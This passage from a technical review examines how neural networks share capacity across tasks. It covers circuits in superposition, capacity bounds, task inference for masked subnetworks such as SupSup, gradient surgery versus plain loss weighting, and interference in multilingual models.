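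If z circuits are active at once, the typical error relative to the signal is about √(zT)·d/D. To keep the error small for every circuit and every input, T must stay below roughly D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. A circuit has d² weights per layer and the large network has D², so the limit depends on the total number of weights, not the number of neurons. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, only 250 circuits fit if each has its own neurons. If one circuit runs at a time, the limit is up to 62,500, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Disjoint masks over the weights could fit just as many, but then something outside the network must supply the right mask.

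The first version of the construction was sound for one layer, but errors build up over several layers faster than it allowed for. An active circuit's signal leaks into inactive circuits that share its neurons. The inactive circuits' weights are still part of the large network, so in the next layer they pass the leaked signal on, partly back to the active circuits. All T circuits contribute to this noise, not just the z active ones. Unless something suppresses the error, it grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever circuits have to share neurons.

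A correction in 2025 solved this by assigning each circuit neuron to only a few neurons of the large network, with no two circuit neurons sharing more than one. It also requires a circuit to output zero when its input is close to zero. If the noise is small enough, a neuron that serves only inactive circuits then stays at zero, which removes the leaked signal. Noise can pass only through the neurons of active circuits, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of layers instead of exponentially. The relation between capacity and the number of weights still holds after the correction.

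The developers then tested the corrected theory by setting a network's weights by hand. They put 557 circuits, each four neurons wide, into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Each circuit had a separate on/off value and, only if that value was 1, rotated a two-dimensional vector of length 1 five times in a row by its own fixed angle. An error of length 1 or more meant the circuit did no better than always guessing the average vector.

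When one circuit was active, the average circuit beat this standard for four rotations, and all 557 beat it for two. When three were active, at least one failed at the first rotation. Errors grew faster than predicted because the noise became strong enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed at zero, and those neurons let through more noise.

The 557 circuits had 2.2 times as many neurons as the large network but less than 1% as many weights, far below the theoretical limit. The theory worked well only when the circuits' weights amounted to less than about 0.4% of the large network's. A network this size reaches that threshold at 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing any neurons. If the same threshold held for a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, 25,000 circuits would fit, ten times as many as without sharing. A design made for rotations could also do better than this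 general method.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a way to avoid noise entirely if exactly one circuit runs at a time. It divides each layer into blocks of neurons, and the input specifies two of them. A large negative bias keeps every other block at zero while the data pass back and forth between the chosen pair. Each pair has its own connecting weights, so it can hold its own circuit, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of blocks. The method requires extra layers to load and unload the data.

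The post gives a reason to doubt constructions that allow noise in intermediate layers. Neural networks can greatly amplify small errors, so the constants that the capacity formulas leave out may be large. The rotation experiment gives this concern some support. A reader commenting on the post pointed out a different weakness. The weights that read the input could send a complete description of the circuit to a general-purpose emulator in the rest of the network, and then, as with SupSup, it would be hard to say that the network itself contained the tasks.

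### Limits on any design

Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network can compute only a limited number of features, however its weights are arranged. A feature here is a yes-or-no property of the input, such as whether two particular inputs are both on.

If one network design can perform any of F different functions depending on its weights, each function needs a different setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(F) bits. For example, there are 1,000! ways to reorder 1,000 inputs, and log₂(1,000!) is about 8,530. A layer with n inputs, n neurons and one-bit weights holds n² bits, so it needs at least 93 neurons to be capable of every reordering.

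More generally, computing m features takes at least on the order of m·log(m) parameters and √(m·log(m)) neurons. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log(n) features, even if some errors are allowed. Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes close to this limit, computing m such pairs with about log(m)·√m neurons when few inputs are on at once. Representing which few features are on can take as few as log(m) neurons. A network can therefore represent far more features than it can compute, so the number it can represent is a poor guide to how many tasks it can perform.

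The bound also limits how far pruning or lower-precision weights can shrink a model without reducing what it can compute. But it applies to designs that must handle every function in a large class. A particular task may have a regular structure that takes fewer bits to describe, and related tasks can share features. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they do not give a maximum number of tasks for a real network.

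Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025) report in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* that capacity can also deteriorate as tasks arrive. They measure capacity by the lowest loss a model can reach on all the tasks so far, take the worst value up to each point in the sequence and add these values up, so a higher total means a worse model. They prove that the total grows without limit if each new task differs from the last by at least some fixed amount, even when training replays old examples. They also observe this growth in experiments on models ranging from small networks that fit sine waves to a language model with 134 million weights.

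The theorem is compatible with a modest loss on every task, because a sum over ever more tasks can still grow without limit. Its proof also assumes that every change of task affects the loss by at least a minimum amount. The theorem concerns weights that all tasks continue to train. With parameter isolation, by contrast, the loss on old tasks cannot rise, so any shortage of capacity affects only the new ones.

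## Picking the right subset when the task is not given

Separate or frozen weights prevent forgetting only if the network applies the right mask to each input. If the two-weight network from the first section, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, runs an input from task B through A's mask, it outputs 1 instead of −1. B's loss is then 4, the same as if the network had completely forgotten B, even though no weight has changed.

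Choosing the subset is trivial when the tasks take inputs of different sizes. For example, a program can tell a house-price record from a digit image before the network runs. The problem arises when several tasks take the same kind of input, such as photographs, and nobody specifies which task each photograph belongs to.

### Who knows the task, and when

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, distinguish cases by whether the network receives the task identity at test time and, if not, whether it must infer that identity. Wortsman and colleagues add the case in which the network does not receive the identity during training either. The table applies these cases to five shuffled-digit tasks.

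| Task known in training | Task known in use | What the network must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Choose among 10 digits |
| Yes | No, tasks share labels | Choose among 10 digits without knowing the shuffling |
| Yes | No, each task has its own labels | Choose among 50 combinations of digit and shuffling |
| No | No, tasks share labels | Choose among 10 digits, having noticed during training when a new task began |

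Scores depend heavily on whether the network is given the task. Van de Ven and Tolias trained networks on five pairs of digits, one pair after another. A network without any protection against forgetting scored 87.19% when it was given the pair an image came from, but 19.90% when it had to choose among all ten digits. A network trained on all five pairs together scored 99.66% and 97.94% under the same two conditions.

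Van de Ven and Tolias consider methods with task-specific subnetworks to be limited to cases where the task is known when the network is used, and *AdaHAT* still addresses only those cases. When tasks share their labels, the network only has to produce the right answer, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) points out that inferring the task is not necessarily the best way to do that.

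### How SupSup infers the task

SupSup, which learns one mask per task over fixed random weights, relies on the idea that the right mask should give a confident output. It measures confidence by the entropy of the output probabilities p:

H = −Σ p·log(p)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. One could run every mask and choose the one with the lowest entropy, but k tasks would then take k runs. SupSup's quickest method uses a single blended run:

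1. Give each mask Mᵢ a coefficient αᵢ = 1/k and add up the masks, so that the network runs on the weights W ⊙ Σ αᵢMᵢ.
2. Run the input through this blended network and compute the entropy of the output.
3. For each mask, compute −∂H/∂αᵢ, the rate at which entropy falls as that mask's coefficient rises.
4. Choose the mask with the highest rate and run the input again with that mask alone.

In an example with two classes and three masks that affect only the last layer, each mask's score is the output for class 1 minus the output for class 2. If the scores are 6, −1 and 1, an equal blend of the masks has their average score, 2, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.88. As each mask's weight in the blend increases, entropy falls at rates of 1.26, −0.21 and 0.21 respectively, so SupSup chooses the first mask.

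The shortcut can also miss the most confident mask. If three masks give scores of −3, 2 and 2, the average is slightly positive, so entropy falls when the coefficient of the second or third mask is raised and rises when the coefficient of the first is raised. Running each mask separately would have favoured the first. Wortsman and colleagues' analysis suggests that a single step can be enough when the tasks are unrelated.

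For similar tasks, they use a slower variant that discards the half of the masks with the lowest rates, rescales the remaining coefficients and repeats until one mask is left. With 36 tasks, this takes six rounds. They tested it on digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, inferring the task from 128 images at a time. Accuracy was 96.13%, compared with 98.01% for separate networks.

Extra output neurons also help. Ten digits need only ten outputs, but Wortsman and colleagues add more that never stand for any class. Training keeps these outputs low when each mask is used on its own task's images. They tend to be higher on another task's images, which is a sign that the mask is wrong. An alternative to entropy uses only the gradients from these extra neurons. The table gives accuracy after 250 shuffled-digit tasks in a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

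| Output neurons | Entropy | Extra neurons only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 57.03% | 88.19% |
| 100 | 92.84% | 94.88% |
| 200 | 95.66% | 95.92% |

### From shuffled digits to photographs

With 500 outputs, SupSup scored 94.91% after learning 250 shuffled-digit tasks, compared with 96.61% for separate networks. It inferred the task from a single image, and inferring the wrong task counted as an error. A smaller network scored 93.45% after learning 2,500 tasks, which required choosing among 25,000 combinations of digit and shuffling. Separate networks scored 94.71%.

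SupSup did almost as well when nobody marked the boundaries between tasks during training. Every 100 batches, it checked whether one mask stood out, and it started a new mask if the rates for all of them were nearly equal. Accuracy was 93.45% after 2,000 tasks and 92.54% after 2,500. The experiment's limit of 2,500 masks caused a final dip.

Tasks made from shuffled digits are unusually easy to tell apart, because an image shuffled for one task is like noise under a mask trained on another. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that task inference works less well on harder and less uniform problems, and that it fails when the model is too confident on the wrong task. Its success also depends on how many images are available. When they added the same inference to BatchEnsemble, which learns multipliers for each task instead of masks, accuracy after 250 tasks was 55.74% with one image and 92.04%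 with 128 images from the same task.

*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested SupSup on ordinary images, one at a time. On CIFAR-10 split into five pairs of classes, SupSup's own inference method reached only 50.2%. Running every subnetwork and taking the class with the highest output did 12 points better, so the paper uses that method for its main results. The right-hand columns add CSI, which trains each subnetwork to recognise unfamiliar images, using rotated copies of its training images as examples.

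| Benchmark | SupSup, task given | SupSup, not given | With CSI, task given | With CSI, not given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 5 tasks | 99.6% | 70.1% | 99.0% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 96.6% | 62.4% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 87.9% | 44.6% | 93.0% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 91.6% | 34.7% | 95.3% | 60.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | 68.4% | 36.5% | 74.1% | 45.7% |

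Splitting CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks instead of 10 leaves only five classes in each, which makes each task easier and raises SupSup's accuracy when the task is given. Its accuracy falls when the task is not given, because the right task is harder to find among 20.

### Accuracy as a product

Kim and colleagues explain these results by splitting the prediction into two parts. If each class belongs to exactly one task, then for an input x

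P(class | x) = P(task | x) × P(class | task, x)

Overall accuracy is task-identification accuracy multiplied by within-task accuracy, if the two kinds of error are independent and a wrong mask always gives a wrong answer. A network that identifies the task correctly 95% of the time and is 93% accurate within each task would then have an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 0.93, or about 88%. If the right mask would also have failed on every misidentified input, accuracy would stay at 93%. If the tasks share ten labels, a wrong mask may give the right answer by chance about one time in ten, which would add half a point to the 88%.

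On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, SupSup scored 44.6% overall and 87.9% when given the task. It therefore identified the right task for only 51% (44.6/87.9) of the images that the right subnetwork would classify correctly. With CSI, this rises to 70%. CSI raised the overall score to 65.1%, mostly through better task identification. Its improvement in within-task accuracy alone would have raised the score only to about 47%.

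Kim and colleagues prove that good task identification and good detection of unfamiliar inputs imply each other. If every subnetwork can reliably recognise inputs from outside its task, only the right one will accept each input. Subnetworks do not learn this in ordinary training, because each is trained only on its own task's data. The outputs of separately trained subnetworks may also be on different scales, so the highest output may come from the wrong one. Rescaling the outputs with a small store of old examples raised accuracy on five TinyImageNet tasks from 45.7% to 51.7% for HAT, another masking method, combined with CSI. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, rescaling barely helped SupSup with CSI.

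### How much task information the weights need

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, proposes a general rule about task identity and forgetting. The context is any signal about the current task, and the context channel capacity C is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that this signal can pass to the weights the network uses. Identifying one of K equally likely tasks takes log₂(K) bits, which is 2.3 bits for five tasks and 11.3 for 2,500. Cheng claims that

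average forgetting ≥ (1 − C/log₂(K)) × maximum forgetting

whenever C is below log₂(K). A network that uses the same weights for every task has C = 0 and should therefore forget as much as possible.

Cheng's main evidence comes from a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network from the context. On five pairs of digits, it scored 98.8% with the correct task identity and 1.2% with the wrong one. A random context gave 10.4%, about the same as guessing. The wrong identity probably did worse than guessing because it produced weights for another pair, so the network named a digit from that pair. Supplying the wrong identity is a useful test of whether a system depends on its context, and it shows how much a wrong choice can reduce accuracy.

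The bound does not hold. Cheng also tested a network that replays 200 stored examples from each old task. This network has C = 0, so the formula predicts that it would forget about 97 points, but it forgot only 12.5. The proof assumes that the task must be identifiable from the weights alone, but the input can also be used to identify it. Van de Ven and Tolias' jointly trained network used one fixed set of weights and still scored 97.94% on all ten digits. The proof also drops a subtracted term without justification. With that term restored, the prediction for five tasks would be about 64 points, still far more than the replay network forgot.

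The comparison between methods is also uneven. The hypernetwork trained on all five tasks jointly, while the methods that forgot most trained on them in sequence. One of these, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. It scored 18.9% in Cheng's experiment, where it was not given the task identity, but 98.64% in van de Ven and Tolias's, where it was. Much of the hypernetwork's 80-point lead may therefore come from knowing the task.

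If K tasks each need their own mask, something must still supply the log₂(K) bits that select it. Cheng's experiment on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes shows how hard it can be to infer those bits from the images. The hypernetwork scored 77.7% when given the task identity but 54.4% when it inferred the context from the pixel averages and variances of a batch. Using loss gradients as the context raised this to 77.0%, but required correct labels for some of the images in use. Since each class belongs to only one task, those labels already identify the task. When the model predicted the labels itself, the gradients were nearly the same for every task.

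### Recent results without task identity

*In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) still describes the lack of a built-in way to choose the right subnetwork as a weakness of parameter isolation. Freezing whole filters lets a network compute every task's answer in one pass, but the network must still choose among them. Vahedifar and colleagues, who freeze the filters with the highest Shapley values, report accuracy both when the task is given and when it is not.

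| Benchmark | Tasks | Task given | Not given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 79.76% | 54.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 71.93% | 44.85% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 57.82% | 41.30% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 50.45% | 34.20% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 40.18% | 25.60% |

Another table in the same paper lists 39.42% instead of 41.30% for ten ImageNet tasks without task identity. Vahedifar and colleagues claim an advantage over DyTox, a method that stores 20,000 old images and scored 40.15%, but only the higher figure supports that claim. They report no score without task identity for Winning SubNetworks.

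When the network was not told which task an input belonged to, its accuracy on the first of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks fell from 90.0% to 33.5% as it learned the other nine. The important filters were frozen, so much of this drop probably came from the growing number of possible classes, which rose from 10 to 100. The paper lists backward transfer of −0.04, but applying the usual formula to its accuracy figures gives about −0.30. Zero backward transfer with known tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network will do when the task is not given.

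Other recent methods use a separate step to find the task:

- *Achieving Deep Continual Learning via Evolution* (2025) runs every task's subnetwork and takes the most confident answer, so the cost grows with the number of tasks.
- *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) combines masks over neurons with detection of unfamiliar inputs, as Kim and colleagues recommend. In Vahedifar and colleagues' tests on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, it scored 66.80% with the identity and 52.85% without.
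- *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025) stores the average features of each class and how they vary. It finds the class average nearest to a new image, then loads the small set of added weights for that class's task.

The last approach avoids comparing the confidence of separately trained subnetworks, but it needs features that already distinguish the tasks. A pretrained model is more likely to have such features than a network with random weights. The approach always picks a known task, even when the input belongs to none of them. *Incremental Learning of Vision-Language Models via Task Subspace Projection and Dynamic LoRA* (2026) reports that existing task-identification modules for vision-language models confuse tasks they have seen with tasks they have not. It proposes learning a separate feature subspace for each task.

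## Interference when all tasks train the same weights

Masks and frozen weights limit which tasks can change a weight. In joint training, every task's examples can change every shared weight, so the tasks can help one another or pull the weights in opposite directions.

### Conflicting gradients

Each task has its own gradient for the shared weights. Two gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

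cos φ = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|) < 0

A small step against one task's gradient then raises the other task's loss. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad that removes the conflicting part of each gradient:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

Suppose task A's gradient is (1, 0) and task B's is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and their lengths are 1 and √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is −0.71. The gradients add up to (0, 1), and a small step against this sum lowers B's loss but leaves A's almost unchanged. PCGrad changes A's gradient to (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to B's original gradient, and likewise changes B's to (0, 1). The new gradients add up to (0.5, 1.5), and a small step against this sum lowers both losses.

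Gradient conflict at one step does not necessarily make the final model worse. Suppose A's loss is ½x² and B's is ½(x − y)², where x and y are the two weights. At x = 1 and y = 2, the gradients are the ones above, yet both losses are zero at x = y = 0. Ordinary training on the summed loss first lowers y, which reduces B's loss. B's gradient on x then becomes smaller than A's, so x begins to fall, and training converges to x = y = 0.

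Yu and colleagues agree that conflict alone does no harm. They attribute the harm to conflict combined with a large difference in gradient length and high curvature, meaning that the gradient changes quickly as the weights move. The longer gradient then dominates the update, and the step helps that gradient's task less and hurts the other task more than one would predict from the gradients.

For two tasks, they prove that one PCGrad step gives a total loss no higher than an ordinary step does if the curvature and step size are large enough and

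cos φ ≤ −2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

In the example, the right-hand side is −0.94, so a cosine of −0.71 does not meet the condition. If B's gradient were five times as long, the right-hand side would be −0.28, and the same cosine would meet it.

*PiKE* (2025) reports that conflict between tasks is rare in large-scale language model training, where task gradients usually point in similar directions or are nearly at right angles. In *TRINITY* (2026), which trains a model to find video highlights, the cosines between the gradients of three tasks were negative early in training and then settled near zero.

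Two tasks can still be competing when the measured cosine between their gradients is near zero. Where their summed loss is lowest, their full gradients must cancel, so the cosine is −1 unless both gradients are zero. Random noise in gradients from small batches can hide this opposition.

### Equal size or equal compute

Comparing the finished network with single-task baselines tests negative transfer more directly, but the result depends on the size of the baselines. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of five tasks: labeling objects, estimating depth, predicting the direction each surface faces (surface normals), detecting keypoints and detecting edges. They weighted every task's loss equally and used 3.9 million training images from scans of about 600 buildings.

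The table shows how joint training changed performance in a network with about 4 million weights. Negative numbers mean the joint network had a higher total loss than the separate ones.

| Baseline | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate networks, each as large as the joint one | −7.56% | −7.23% | −10.69% | −19.00% |
| Smaller separate networks with the same total compute | −1.15% | +4.23% | +4.86% | +0.34% |

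Compute here means the number of multiplications and additions needed to process an image. In the first row, five separate networks together use five times as much compute as the joint network. In the second row, each separate network uses a fifth as much.

The same five-task network is therefore 19% worse than separate networks in the equal-size comparison but slightly better in the equal-compute comparison. The equal-size comparison measures what tasks lose by sharing a network. The equal-compute comparison is more useful to an engineer who has a fixed amount of compute for running the tasks, but a joint network can perform better in it merely because very small separate networks perform badly, so a gain there does not show that the tasks helped one another.

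### Which tasks help one another

Standley and colleagues trained one network on each pair of tasks and compared it with two half-size networks trained separately, one per task. Sharing a network with surface normal prediction helped the other tasks most, and the table shows how each task's performance changed when it did.

| Task | 4 million weights | 16.5 million weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling objects | +8.50% | +10.81% |
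| Depth | +2.48% | +7.12% |
| Keypoints | +1.37% | +88.98% |
| Edges | +12.33% | +71.59% |

The help went mostly to the partner tasks. Averaged over the four pairings, performance on surface normals itself fell by 4.82% in the smaller network and 4.13% in the larger one.

Which tasks trained well together depended on the size of the network. Training with object labelling made edge detection 34.64% worse in the smaller network but 27.80% better in the larger one. Across all pairs of tasks, results in the two networks were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

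The average effect of pairing tasks rose from −1.15% in the smaller network to +13.54% in the larger one, and Standley and colleagues conclude that tasks are much more likely to benefit from joint training in a larger network. Their tables support this only weakly. The number of improvements rose from 11 to 12 out of 20, and without five very large gains, four on edges and one on keypoints, the larger network's average is −0.3%. Standley and colleagues did not search for the best training settings, so some of the large gains may reflect poorly trained baselines.

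When the larger network was trained on 5% of the images, joint training improved only 8 of the 20 results. This contradicts the common assumption that joint training helps most when data are scarce.

Similarity between tasks also did not reliably predict whether they would interfere. Depth and surface normals both describe three-dimensional shape, and in an earlier study that adapted networks trained on one task to another, they had the strongest relationship of any of these pairs. Trained jointly in the smaller network, they did 0.54% worse on average. In a second set of tasks, though, four closely related 3D tasks nearly all helped one another.

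Standley and colleagues therefore recommend measuring which combinations of tasks work and choosing the best set of networks within a compute budget. In the smaller-network experiments, the best groups with 2.5 units of compute outperformed five separate networks using 5 units. With 5 units, the best solution used one network for each task but trained three of them on additional tasks and ignored their outputs for those tasks.

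Training every combination takes a lot of compute, so they also predicted the losses of larger groups from those of pairs. If a task has a loss of 0.1 with one partner and 0.5 with another, its predicted loss when trained with both is the average, 0.3. Groups chosen this way performed almost as well as those from the full search. With five tasks, however, the method still required training more than half of the candidate networks.

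### Gradient surgery or plain weighting

PCGrad is meant to make joint training work without separating the tasks. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues report 71% accuracy with PCGrad, compared with 67.7% for independent networks. On 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, a network trained with PCGrad solved about 70%, while one trained with ordinary joint training solved fewer than half. Separate networks also solved 70%, but needed about 15 million more training samples.

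Several successors to PCGrad handle conflicting gradients differently. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) describes Gradient Sign Dropout, which randomly discards one side of a conflict, and Gradient Vaccine, which can adjust gradients even when their cosine similarity is positive. A third method, CAGrad, stays close to the average gradient while trying to improve every task. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to prove where training will end.

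Two studies in 2022 found that these methods may be unnecessary. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added up the task losses and used standard techniques against overfitting, such as penalising large weights and stopping training early. No specialised method consistently did better than this in their tests on overlapping digits, 40 facial attributes, street scenes and simulated robot tasks.

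The specialised methods were often much slower than plain training. PCGrad took about 35 times as long on the facial attributes, because it computed a separate gradient for each of the 40 tasks. On the 50 robot tasks, plain training took about 15 hours and PCGrad took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues believe plain training did poorly in Yu and colleagues' robot experiments because the rewards were not put on a common scale.

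Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting. With more than two tasks, PCGrad is equivalent to randomly reweighting the task losses during training. When they removed the usual protections against overfitting, the specialised methods delayed it, but stopping plain training earlier gave comparable accuracy.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also defend plain training, but they tune the weight of each task's loss. They trained small models to translate English into French and Chinese, using nine mixtures of the two languages and six learning rates. The best of these 54 models formed a curve along which improving one language made the other worse. The specialised methods reached other points on this curve but did not improve on it.

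The one-weight network from the first section, in which task A needs w = 1 and task B needs w = −1, shows how this can happen. If A's loss is multiplied by a and B's by 1 − a, their sum is lowest at w = 2a − 1. Varying a from 0 to 1 reaches every value of w between −1 and 1, and at each of these values neither loss can be lowered without raising the other. PCGrad stops at any value of w strictly between −1 and 1, because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and the projection removes both. If training starts at w = 0.9, PCGrad leaves A's loss at 0.01 and B's at 3.61. Plain weighting with a = 0.95 gives the same result, but lets the user choose the trade-off.

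Yu and colleagues acknowledge that PCGrad can stop early when gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but they expect the noise in small batches to make this unlikely in practice. Weighting the task losses can reach every best trade-off when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), but neural network losses generally are not. The experiments therefore matter more than the theory here.

Those experiments also suggest why earlier papers had found an advantage for the specialised methods. On the facial attributes, published error rates for plain training ranged from 8.71% to 9.99%. In Xin and colleagues' tests, error was 9.23% with plain training and 9.35% with PCGrad. They also found that results varied six to seven times as much across just three widely spaced learning rates as across random seeds, so an apparent improvement could easily come from a badly tuned baseline.

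Extra compute was more useful for enlarging the model than for separate gradients. Calculating separate gradients cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A deeper model with plain weighting ran at about that speed and improved the trade-off between the two languages.

The two studies differ on whether weighting the task losses equally is enough. In the street scenes, the loss for labelling objects was about ten times as large as the loss for depth. Kurin and colleagues still found nothing clearly better than equal weights, but most of Xin and colleagues' best models used a weight below 0.2 for object labelling.

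Later work raises two main objections to plain weighting. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) points out that weighting tasks equally can leave some performing poorly. *AutoScale* (2025) objects that finding better task weights usually takes several training runs, and proposes a way to find them in one. Xin and colleagues concede that their own search took too much computation for routine use.

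*GCond* (2025) instead argues for a gentler form of gradient surgery. It reports that PCGrad's constant projections keep some gradients in conflict, while its own method soon reduces the sharpest conflicts. But less conflict during training does not necessarily mean a better final model.

Recent applications mostly favour the simpler approach. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) found that switching at random between two tasks brought the gradient cosine close to zero, and judged gradient surgery unnecessary because it would roughly double the computation needed for gradients. In *TRINITY*, a conflict-reducing method made the early fluctuations smaller but did not change where the cosines settled. Each result comes from a single application and does not repeat the broad 2022 comparisons. The evidence is less certain for reinforcement learning, which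 Xin and colleagues did not test. On Kurin and colleagues' 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher than that of plain training, but not significantly so.

### Model size and the mix of data

*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* measures interference against a model of the same size that learns only one language pair:

I = (single-pair loss − multilingual loss) / single-pair loss

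If the losses are 2.0 and 2.1, I is −0.05, and the negative sign indicates interference. Interference faded in the larger models, which had 176 million and about 700 million weights. It was severe in the models with 11 million and 44 million weights when English–Spanish made up a fifth of 75 million training examples.

The ratio of weights to data seems to matter more than the number of weights alone. A model with 176 million weights and 15.2 million Spanish examples behaved much like one with a quarter of the weights and a quarter of the examples. Larger models could benefit from a very uneven mix of languages. With 3.8 million Spanish examples and 32 times as many in other languages, the largest model's loss on Spanish was more than 10% lower than that of a model trained on Spanish alone.

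Developers can control the mix with a setting called the sampling temperature, T. They raise each language's share of the data to the power 1/T and rescale the results to total 100%. If two languages have 90% and 10% of the data, training keeps those shares at T = 1, but changes them to 75% and 25% at T = 2, and to 61% and 39% at T = 5. Earlier work often used T = 5, but in the larger models, values of 1 or 2 were often better both for languages with much data and for those with little. Some reports of severe interference may therefore have resulted from a poor choice of T.

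Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied language models with 10 million to 8 billion weights in 774 training runs. They fitted this formula for the loss on one language:

L = L∞ + A·K^0.11 / N^α + B·K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the amount of training text per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. With N and D fixed, quadrupling K raises the middle term, which reflects limited model size, by 16%. It lowers the last term, which reflects limited data, by 5%, because training on one language also helps the model with the others.

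According to the formula, a model can cover four times as many languages without a higher loss if it has 1.4 times as many weights and trains on 2.74 times as much text in total. That takes about 3.8 times as much compute. Four separate models of the original size, each covering a quarter of the languages, would together need four times the original compute and weights. Joint training therefore saves little compute but a lot of storage. The estimate assumes equal amounts of text for every language and doesn't account for repeated text.

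Adding weights can also reduce interference, even if the model doesn't use many more of them for each input. A mixture-of-experts model has alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and chooses which to use for each token. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used one expert at a time in each mixture-of-experts layer. It compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, keeping the amount of text for each of the original 12 the same.

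| Experts per layer | Rise in loss on the original 12 languages |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

Using 32 experts reduced the harm from adding languages by 83%. For one model size, Dag and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds, and the reductions were 84%, 83% and 66%. Adding experts also increases the number of stored weights, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from separating the languages and how much from the extra capacity.

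An average can also hide worse performance on individual tasks. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages, 1.92 times the original compute restored the average loss, but the model still did worse on 32 of the original 50 languages. A model trained with 2.32 times the original compute matched or improved on the original for all 50.

How large a model must be to avoid interference depends on the tasks. In *LLMs as Idiomatic Decompilers* (2026), which trained models to recover source code from machine instructions, adding a second programming language hurt a model with 4 billion weights and helped one with 8 billion. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found clear harm from adding languages during fine-tuning only in a model with 0.6 billion weights, and on only one of two tasks.

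More data may not solve the problem if the model stays the same size. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) trained models to convert informal spelling into standard words. With 12 languages, performance fell by about 40% when the total amount of data grew with each added language, and by 52% when the total stayed fixed. The experiment did not separate the effect of interference from the effect of having fewer weights per language.

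Similar patterns appear when the tasks are subjects rather than languages. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) attributes part of the effect to competition for a model's limited capacity, so changing one subject's share of the data can affect all the others. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimates how much each subject helps or harms coding, mathematics and instruction following. The mixtures it predicted to be best outperformed those it predicted to be worst on all three tasks at both model sizes tested.

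A good mixture may still leave some loss. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) combined two specialised subjects with general text. Choosing each subject's share separately narrowed the gap to models trained on English and only one of the subjects, but did not close it.

### Similar and partly similar tasks

The evidence on similarity between languages is mixed. In the translation study, French helped Spanish more than Chinese did when there were only 118,000 Spanish examples and the model was large enough. With 15.2 million examples, choosing French or Chinese made little difference.

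Longpre and colleagues found a clearer effect across 38 languages. Their score is zero when a model trained equally on two languages needs twice as much text as a single-language model to reach the same loss, and negative when it needs more. The score averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for other pairs. They measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. As with surface normals, the help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much the second helped the first.

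*Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that partly overlapping tasks interfere with one another, while very similar and very different ones do not. Its own experiments examine how the connections within a whole set of tasks affect learning. The result goes back at least to *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), which found that image networks forgot most when tasks were moderately similar. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) reproduced this in a network with only eight hidden neurons. The network first learned to distinguish T-shirts from high heels, then learned a second task that blended these images and labels with those of long-sleeved shirts and trainers. It forgot the first task most when the blend was about half and half.

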